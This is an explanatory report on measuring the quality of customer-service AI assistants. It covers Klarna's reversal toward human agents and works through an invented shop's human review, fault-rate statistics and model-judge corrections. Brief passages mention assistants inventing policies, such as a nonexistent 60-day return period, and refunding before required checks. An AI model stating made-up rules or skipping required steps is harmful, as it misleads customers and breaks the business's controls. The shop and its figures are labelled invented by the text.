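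Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering, tried Klarna's assistant in 2024. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes him as finding it underwhelming. It recited the help documents and quickly passed him to a person, though he praised it for not making things up. One person's test is weak evidence, but it shows how a short chat can end without an answer. Klarna's published figures don't show whether such a chat counted as handled by the assistant.

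Equal satisfaction scores can also hide a large difference. If 90% of an assistant's chats are simple and average 4.5 out of five, while the complex remainder average 2.5, its overall average is 4.3. Human agents whose chats are split evenly between simple ones rated 4.4 and complex ones rated 4.2 also average 4.3, although they do far better on the complex requests.

Of these figures, the fall in repeat inquiries is the best evidence of quality, because a customer with a solved problem usually doesn't come back. But customers who give up don't come back either, and Klarna published no comparison with a group that kept the old service. In *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March 2025), chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski admits that Klarna had not been especially good at telephone menus and help pages, so some of the improvement may have come from offering decent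 self-service of any kind.

Speed is a fairer measure when the result is fixed in advance. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an adviser at the cosmetics company used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now types a request instead. If the customer gets the same code either way, the minutes saved are a real gain. The 64% drop in handling time doesn't show whether the customer should have had a discount at all.

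### What Siemiatkowski said about quality

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person, and said Klarna would invest in the quality of its human support.

His remark didn't go as far as admitting that the assistant had failed, though many people took it that way. It may have concerned the human agents as much as the software. Klarna was outsourcing the work of "the few thousand human agents", as he calls them in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. In March's article, he says the outsourced agents that companies have traditionally used have little product knowledge and follow rigid templates. The new hiring began with two freelance agents in a pilot scheme, according to Ivanova, who also quotes a spokesperson insisting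 that the company was "very much still AI-first".

Outsiders offered their own explanations for Klarna's reversal. Julie Geller of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told CX Dive that customers had grown frustrated with impersonal service and limited access to people. Amiram Shachar, who runs a security company, told Goldman that the reversal came after complaints about invented answers. Klarna's quoted statements don't support Shachar's explanation, and Orosz's test gives some reason to doubt it.

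Klarna's spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two thirds of inquiries, that response times had improved by 82% since launch, and that repeat issues were down 25%. These are the launch figures again, since a drop from 11 minutes to two is 82%. Either nothing had changed in fifteen months or the company was repeating its old numbers. Either way, no one could have detected from these figures the loss of quality that the chief executive described that same month.

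Klarna probably had the data to find the problem earlier. Siemiatkowski later explained that the assistant often handles basic tasks, such as checking a payment, more efficiently than people do, while satisfaction with complex problems tends to be higher with a skilled agent. Klarna would probably have seen this pattern if it had measured satisfaction and repeat contacts separately for each type of request, including what happened after a handover. Nubank's team warned that a company can raise either satisfaction or the self-service rate at the expense of the other, and these separate measurements would also have guarded against that.

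Human review should have worked here too. Poor handling of complex requests is not rare, so a modest sample from each type of request would probably have included many examples. Reviewers would also have had to read the outsourced agents' replies to avoid blaming the assistant for a weakness with another cause. A model judge could have covered more chats and counted the unanswered questions, but it would have been less reliable at assessing empathy, one of the qualities Klarna said it wanted from people. Public test scores could have helped Klarna choose a model, but not decide which customers should reach a person.

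### Klarna's support in late 2026

The assistant has kept growing. In GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025), Siemiatkowski puts the savings at $60 million. By about August 2026 the company's estimate had reached 1,000 full-time agents, according to Female Invest's *Klarna Had a Good Quarter. So Why Did the Stock Fall?*

Klarna's assistant provides the basic service, and human agents serve customers who want a person. Some of those agents are Klarna's own customers, who work part-time from home. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, quotes Siemiatkowski as saying these agents' satisfaction scores are "through the roof", but he gave no number. He also repeated that Klarna had focused too much on cost, and said nobody at the company had lost their job to the assistant. Klarna had instead cut back on outsourcing and not replaced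 people who left.

On November 17, 2026, Klarna gave a small group of early users access to a separate assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of* (2026). If customers start arranging returns there, the support assistant may handle fewer chats without a change in the quality of its answers.

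## A human review designed step by step

Air Canada, Anysphere and Klarna have published little about how they checked replies before launch, but there is some evidence of what other companies do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed AI agent builders between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Of the 31 survey respondents who said how they evaluated an agent in use or in a pilot, 74% named human checking, 52% named model judges and 39% named both. Of the 20 teams the researchers interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set and relied instead on live tests, user feedback and monitoring.

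The 74% overstates how many teams review replies in the sense used here, because Pan and colleagues also count people who approve an agent's actions while it works, such as an engineer who carries out a repair the agent has suggested. Such approvals protect customers, but they produce a fault rate only if someone records the rejections. The figure is also based on only 31 answers. Even for a random sample of that size, the 95% interval would run from 57% to 86%, and many of these respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks.

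This section uses the shop that sold the cracked blender as an example of how to design a fuller review. The shop and all its figures are invented.

### The decision and the first hundred conversations

The shop's assistant prepares refunds, and an employee approves each one. The manager is considering letting the assistant pay refunds without approval, and decides in advance to allow this only if the review shows that fewer than 5% of refund conversations contain a fault. Without a limit set beforehand, the manager could easily find reasons to accept 7%. The decision also affects the sample. Only 5% of the shop's conversations concern refunds, so a simple random sample of 500 would contain about 25 of them, too few to estimate the fault rate precisely.

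Before anyone writes a rubric, an employee who knows the refund rules reads old conversations and notes whatever looks wrong. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call this the most important part of testing an AI product. The employee then sorts similar notes into named types of fault and counts each type. In *AI Evals*, a longer guide based on courses they have taught to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, they suggest a pool of about 100 varied conversations. The employee should read at least 30 before a model suggests any faults, because its guesses could influence what the employee notices.

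A rubric written too early has the same effect. The guide gives the example of a support assistant that correctly transfers refund requests to a person. A reviewer checking only whether it followed the policy would pass every conversation, and might realise how frustrating the process is only after reading several. The reviewer should also record problems the model didn't cause, because they still affect customers. For example, the assistant may be unable to provide a tracking link because nobody built that function.

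The guide says these are opinions from experience. A fault that affects 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100, so the employee adds conversations that ended in a refused refund or a repeat contact. Complaints alone would be a poor basis for choosing them. Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, report that users of an Adobe assistant gave no feedback on 76% of interactions, and that one person supplied about 30% of the feedback received.

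### Questions that a conversation can pass or fail

From the notes, the shop writes five questions:

| Question | Example of a pass | Example of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does a current document support every rule the assistant stated? | It gives the 30-day return period from the policy | It mentions a 60-day period that no document contains |
| Do the records match what it told the customer? | It announces a refund of €64, and the order system shows one | It announces a refund, but the payment failed |
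| Did it complete the required steps before acting? | It gets a photograph before refunding the €64 blender | It refunds the blender first and asks for the photograph afterwards |
| Did it deal with the whole request? | It refuses a late return and explains how to use the guarantee | It answers the question about delivery and ignores the one about the refund |
| Did it hand over when it should have? | It passes on an unclear photograph with a summary | It asks for a third photograph after the customer has asked for a person |

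A reviewer can mark a question as not applicable. Without that option, reviewers might fail a conversation on a question that doesn't apply to it, as Nubank's judge did at first. A conversation is faulty if it fails any question.

*AI Evals* recommends pass-or-fail questions over five-point scales because people draw the line between a 3 and a 4 differently and often choose the middle to avoid a decision. The measured advantage is less clear. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), three coders answering questions about research papers agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of multiple-choice questions with one answer. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51 and 0.52, so the yes-or-no questions were no more reliable by that measure. The shop's stronger reason for using pass-or-fail questions is that the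 manager needs a count of faulty refunds, which an average rating of 3.8 doesn't provide.

The form also needs space for problems outside the five questions. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an assistant that takes food and drink orders. A model judge assessed its conversations, using only the categories of intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge noted a problem with the customer's basket or the order confirmation in 114 test conversations and filed 113 of them under brand voice, so anyone reading the totals would have tried to improve the assistant's tone.

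Finally, reviewers record how serious each fault is. At Adobe, Maharaj and colleagues reserved the highest severity level for answers that look right but are wrong, because users can't protect themselves from these errors. The second level covered visible failures that users couldn't get past, and the third covered those they could solve by rephrasing. On this scale, the invented 60-day return period is worse than a misunderstanding that the customer corrects in the next message.

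### What the reviewers see

The review screen shows the conversation beside the order, the tool calls, the passages the search returned and the policy in force on the day of the conversation. The reviewer needs that day's policy because a reply that was correct in March may break a rule introduced in April. *AI Evals* recommends displaying the result of an action, such as the confirmation email or the changed record. The reviewer then doesn't have to interpret a tool call to check whether the customer got her refund. Long tool outputs can stay collapsed until someone needs them.

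Reviewers don't see which version of the assistant wrote a reply or how a model judge rated it. When the shop compares two versions, its software mixes their conversations in one queue, so if the reviewers become stricter in the second week, the change affects both versions equally. A reviewer may still recognise a new model by its longer sentences.

The software also masks personal details by replacing names, addresses and card numbers. It keeps prices and dates because the refund rules depend on them. Each customer needs the same replacement name throughout so that a reviewer can notice if the assistant opened someone else's order. Automatic masking can miss a telephone number typed in the middle of a sentence, so an employee with access to the originals checks some of the masked conversations before the review. If masking would remove the evidence, that employee reviews the original. *AI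 Evals* treats invented conversations as a last resort, partly because they cannot show how often a fault occurs with real customers.

### Who reviews, and how they settle disagreements

The same guide recommends that most small and medium-sized companies have one in-house expert decide what counts as good. It advises against outsourcing this work, because outsiders don't know the unwritten rules. Adobe instead had trained non-experts label large numbers of masked conversations, with several people on each task, and had specialists analyse samples of the errors. That makes sense for simple labels, but a refund decision often depends on an exception that only experienced staff know. The shop therefore chooses two refund employees as reviewers and lets the head of refunds settle disputes.

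A single reviewer would probably miss too much. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently mark 80 test conversations. The first found defects in 15 and the second in nine, with eight in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations. Careful reviewers can also raise false alarms, but in seven of the eight disputed conversations, one of them had missed a real defect. The company would have reported a defect rate of 19% from the first person's marks alone and 11% from the second's.

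In the shop, both reviewers independently mark all 200 refund conversations in the sample and 50 from each of the other two groups, then go through the disagreements. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) lists unclear instructions, too little training and a subjective task as possible causes of low agreement. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a kappa value alone doesn't show which cause applies.

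Suppose refunds above €50 require a photograph, and the assistant refunds a €48 kettle without one, although delivery had brought the order to €53. One reviewer fails the conversation and the other passes it. The head of refunds decides that the limit applies to the price of the item and adds the kettle to the rubric as an example. The reviewers then re-mark every conversation the rule affects, including those they had agreed on, since both may have misread the rule in the same way.

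### A fault rate from 500 conversations

The shop draws a random sample from each type of request in the past month. After settling their disagreements, the reviewers have these results:

| Type of request | Share of traffic | Reviewed | Faulty | Fault rate | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 150 | 3 | 2% | 1.4 points |
| Account | 25% | 150 | 9 | 6% | 1.5 points |
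| Refund | 5% | 200 | 24 | 12% | 0.6 points |

They found faults in 36 of 500 conversations, or 7.2%. That figure is too high for the shop as a whole because refunds make up 40% of the sample but only 5% of the traffic. The correct calculation weights each group by its share of the traffic:

overall fault rate = 0.70 × 3/150 + 0.25 × 9/150 + 0.05 × 24/200 = 3.5%

The margin of error adds up the uncertainty in each group:

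margin = 1.96 × √(sum over groups of share² × rate × (1 − rate) / number reviewed)

This gives a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.3%. The interval is approximate because the routine group contains just three faults. That group accounts for over 70% of the uncertainty. If the reviewers had missed three other faulty conversations in the routine group, the true overall rate would be 4.9%, but three missed among the refunds would hardly change it.

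The manager's decision concerns refunds. The shop found 24 faults in 200 refund requests, which gives an interval of 8% to 17% for the refund fault rate. Even the lower end is above the manager's limit of 5%, so employees continue to approve refunds. To measure the overall rate as precisely as possible with 500 conversations, the shop would have reviewed about 280 routine, 170 account and 50 refund requests. That would have shrunk the overall margin to about 1.5 points, but six faults in 50 refund requests would have widened the refund interval to roughly 6% to 24%.

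### Rare faults and small improvements

If reviewers read 300 random conversations and find no invented policy, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, 300 conversations would contain no such fault about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). Dividing three by the number of conversations gives a quick estimate of this limit. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a month, up to about 100 customers a month could be reading about rules that don't exist.

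To find such faults, staff can search for replies that mention a number of days or the word "policy" and check them against the documents. This takes less time than reading more random conversations. They can also question the assistant about each policy page and about problems that no document covers, as Air Canada and Anysphere could have done. The 3.5% must exclude faults found in these ways, because staff searched for them rather than finding them in randomly chosen conversations.

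Improvements are hard to measure for a similar reason. The sample-size formula for the energy broker's emails has a counterpart for two fault rates, p₁ and p₂, with the same 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

conversations per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a rate of 4% from a rate of 2% takes about 1,140 conversations per version. At ten minutes per conversation, reviewing both versions would take 380 hours. Detecting a drop in the refund fault rate from 12% to 6% would take only about 350 conversations per version.

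The shop can reduce the work by giving both versions the same customer messages. In the best case, where the new version fixes half of the old one's faults and adds none, about 390 pairs are enough, which means 780 readings instead of 2,280. This works well for single replies, but in a longer conversation the customer's recorded messages may answer questions that the new version didn't ask.

### Correcting a model judge's count

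A model judge could read all 10,000 conversations. Suppose it flags 8% of them. On conversations that experts have marked, it caught 80% of the faulty ones and cleared 95% of the good ones, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true fault rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of faults caught − false-alarm rate)

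The estimated fault rate here is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. In 1,000 conversations, 40 would be faulty, and the judge would flag 32 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 960 good ones, for a total of 80.

The corrected fault rate depends heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate. It is 6.5% if the judge really clears 97% of good conversations, and 1.4% if it clears 93%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the shop measured the judge on 200 good and 50 faulty conversations, the interval would be roughly 0% to 8%. If an expert instead read 250 random conversations and found ten faulty ones, it would be 2.2% to 7.2%. With faults this rare, the shop would learn more about its fault rate from human review than from the corrected judge.

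Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and then collecting more of the kind that adds most to the uncertainty, which for the shop means good conversations. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = fault rate in the human sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the human sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the experts', and is about 0.39 for this judge. If the judge flags 8% of all conversations but 10% of the 250 the expert read, the sample probably contained more faults than usual, so the estimate falls from 4% to 3.2%. A judge of this quality makes 250 human readings about as informative as 350, which is useful but does not replace human review.

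Researchers disagree about whether a company can measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every version. Lee and colleagues show that the first correction still works when the share of faulty replies changes, provided the judge's error rates depend only on whether a reply is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this condition on exam questions and found that it can fail badly. Fiedler measured a judge's quality by adding the share of correct answers it recognises to the share of wrong answers it recognises and subtracting one, so a judge that guesses scores zero. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the worse one. The study used exam answers rather than support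 replies, but Schultzberg's example pointed to the same risk, so the shop should label some conversations from each version.

The correction cannot work if the automatic check flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the true rate. This happened in one batch of 100 test conversations, where the check that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged none and human review confirmed 23 defects. The judge's quality scores reflected some of the problems, but the check didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

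A judge is better suited to choosing which conversations people read first. In the shop, 40% of the conversations it flags would be faulty, compared with 4% of random ones. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do something similar. They send the judge's low-confidence cases to experts, who also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

### Tired reviewers and changing standards

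The review involves 900 readings: 100 before the rubric, 500 for the sample and 300 second markings. At ten minutes each, that is 150 hours. If each of the two reviewers spends three hours a day on it, they need five weeks, and the assistant or the policy may change during that time.

Fatigue is probably a problem, but there is little evidence of how serious it is. *AI Evals* recommends smaller batches, keyboard shortcuts and a display of how much work remains, but does not measure whether reviewers then make fewer mistakes. Mei and colleagues coded fewer papers than planned because the task was so difficult, which is evidence of a heavy workload but not of worse judgements. The shop could measure the effect itself by returning 40 settled conversations to the queue, half in the morning and half in the late afternoon, and comparing the new marks with the old ones.

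Reviewers also change their standards as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift and found that grading outputs helps people work out what they want. It recommends reconsidering the grades whenever the outputs change. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same behaviour but asks how much of it is real improvement and how much is adjustment to the examples at hand. If the first 30 conversations all contain rambling replies, the reviewers may write a strict rule on length that makes little sense for the assistant's next version. The shop can test a new rule on conversations the reviewers did not draw on when writing it. If it adopts the rule during the review, the reviewers must apply it to the earlier conversations too, or the fault rate will rise even though the assistant hasn't changed.

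Another pair of reviewers might also get a different result. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), two people with identical instructions judged whether an AI companion's new statement about itself added anything to its earlier ones. They agreed on 58 of 100 pairs, only slightly more than the 50 expected if both had answered by coin toss. A good rubric should produce more agreement, because "refunded the blender before receiving a photograph" is more specific than "adds anything", but confirming that requires testing the rubric with two people.

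Researchers often leave out the details that others would need to repeat a human evaluation. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers by hand. Only about half described the reviewers' guidelines, and hardly any explained how large a sample they needed. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) suggests that human evaluations cannot always be reproduced partly because of past reporting standards, and that the difficulty of measuring text quality may also contribute. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth in a series of shared projects on this problem. The shop should keep its rubric, its sampling rules and the marks each reviewer gave before the discussion. Once a year, two other employees can mark a hundred of the same conversations again.

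To shorten the delay, *AI Evals* suggests reading 10 to 20 conversations a week between larger reviews. If the shop picked 15 at random, a fault that affects 1% of conversations would turn up in only about one week in seven. The guide sensibly recommends looking at unusual cases each week, such as very long conversations or repeated attempts, and doing a larger review after an incident or a change of model.

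### From faults to repeatable tests

Once reviewers have confirmed a fault, a program can often check for it. To test whether the assistant still refunds the blender too early, the shop saves the customer's messages, a copy of the order and the policy that applied. The test passes if the assistant doesn't call the refund tool before a photograph arrives. The shop adds a second test with a €20 mug, which needs no photograph, because an assistant that asks every customer for a photograph would pass the first test. Invented rules are harder to catch with a program, so a model judge or a person has to check replies for them.

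Each test needs several attempts for the same reason that τ-bench uses pass^k. The pass rate on these tests doesn't show the share of faulty conversations in live support, because the shop chose the tests from past failures. When a policy changes, an employee has to correct the affected tests before the next run.

As the collection grows, running all of it after every change becomes slow. In September 2026, She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, examined this problem at Meta, where an assistant that answers employees' data questions takes about three hours to complete a 519-question test. They used 574 past runs, the earlier half to choose questions and the later half to see how closely a partial run matched the full score. With 200 questions, the average errors were:

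| How the 200 questions were chosen | Average error |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.8 points |
| A fixed set covering all levels of difficulty | 1.4 points |
| One at a time, depending on the answers so far | 1.0 point |

To build the fixed set, She and Lin ordered the questions by difficulty, divided them into 200 groups of nearly equal size and took the middle question from each. Meta adopted this method although the third method was more accurate. With a fixed set, developers can run all the questions in parallel and compare results on the same question from one run to the next. The set also worked about as well on 299 runs of five other types of agent. She and Lin recommend choosing the questions again after major changes to the system and running the full test from time to time.

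An average error of 1.4 points is small if a developer wants to know whether the score is near 70% or 80%, but large if the developer is looking for the improvement from 96% to 98% that comes from halving a 4% fault rate. The study compared only total scores, as marked by an automated grader, and didn't measure how often a partial run misses a fault that has returned. A fixed set of 200 leaves out 319 of the 519 questions, and if the blender refund is among them, the shop won't notice that the old mistake is back until the next full run. The shop should run every refund test after each change, use a subset only for less serious faults, and run the full collection before each release.
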